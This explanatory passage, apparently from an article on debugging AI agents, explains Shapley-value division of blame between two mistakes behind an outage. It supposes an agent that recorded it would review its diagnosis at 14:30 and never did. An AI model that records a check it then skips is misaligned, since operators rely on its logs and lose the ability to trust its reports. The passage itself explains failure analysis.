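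Sometimes two steps share the blame. The agent also recorded that it would review its diagnosis at 14:30. Suppose it never did, and that the review would have caught the leak. The outage then needed both mistakes, and correcting either one would have prevented it, so each would look fully responsible when the investigator replayed it alone. Shah divides the blame with the *Shapley value*, which averages how much difference a step makes over every order in which the mistakes could be added. In either order, the first mistake does no harm by itself and the second causes the whole outage, so each gets half the blame. The shop could prevent a repeat by fixing either, but a reliable review at 14:30 would also catch wrong diagnoses that have nothing to do with memory.
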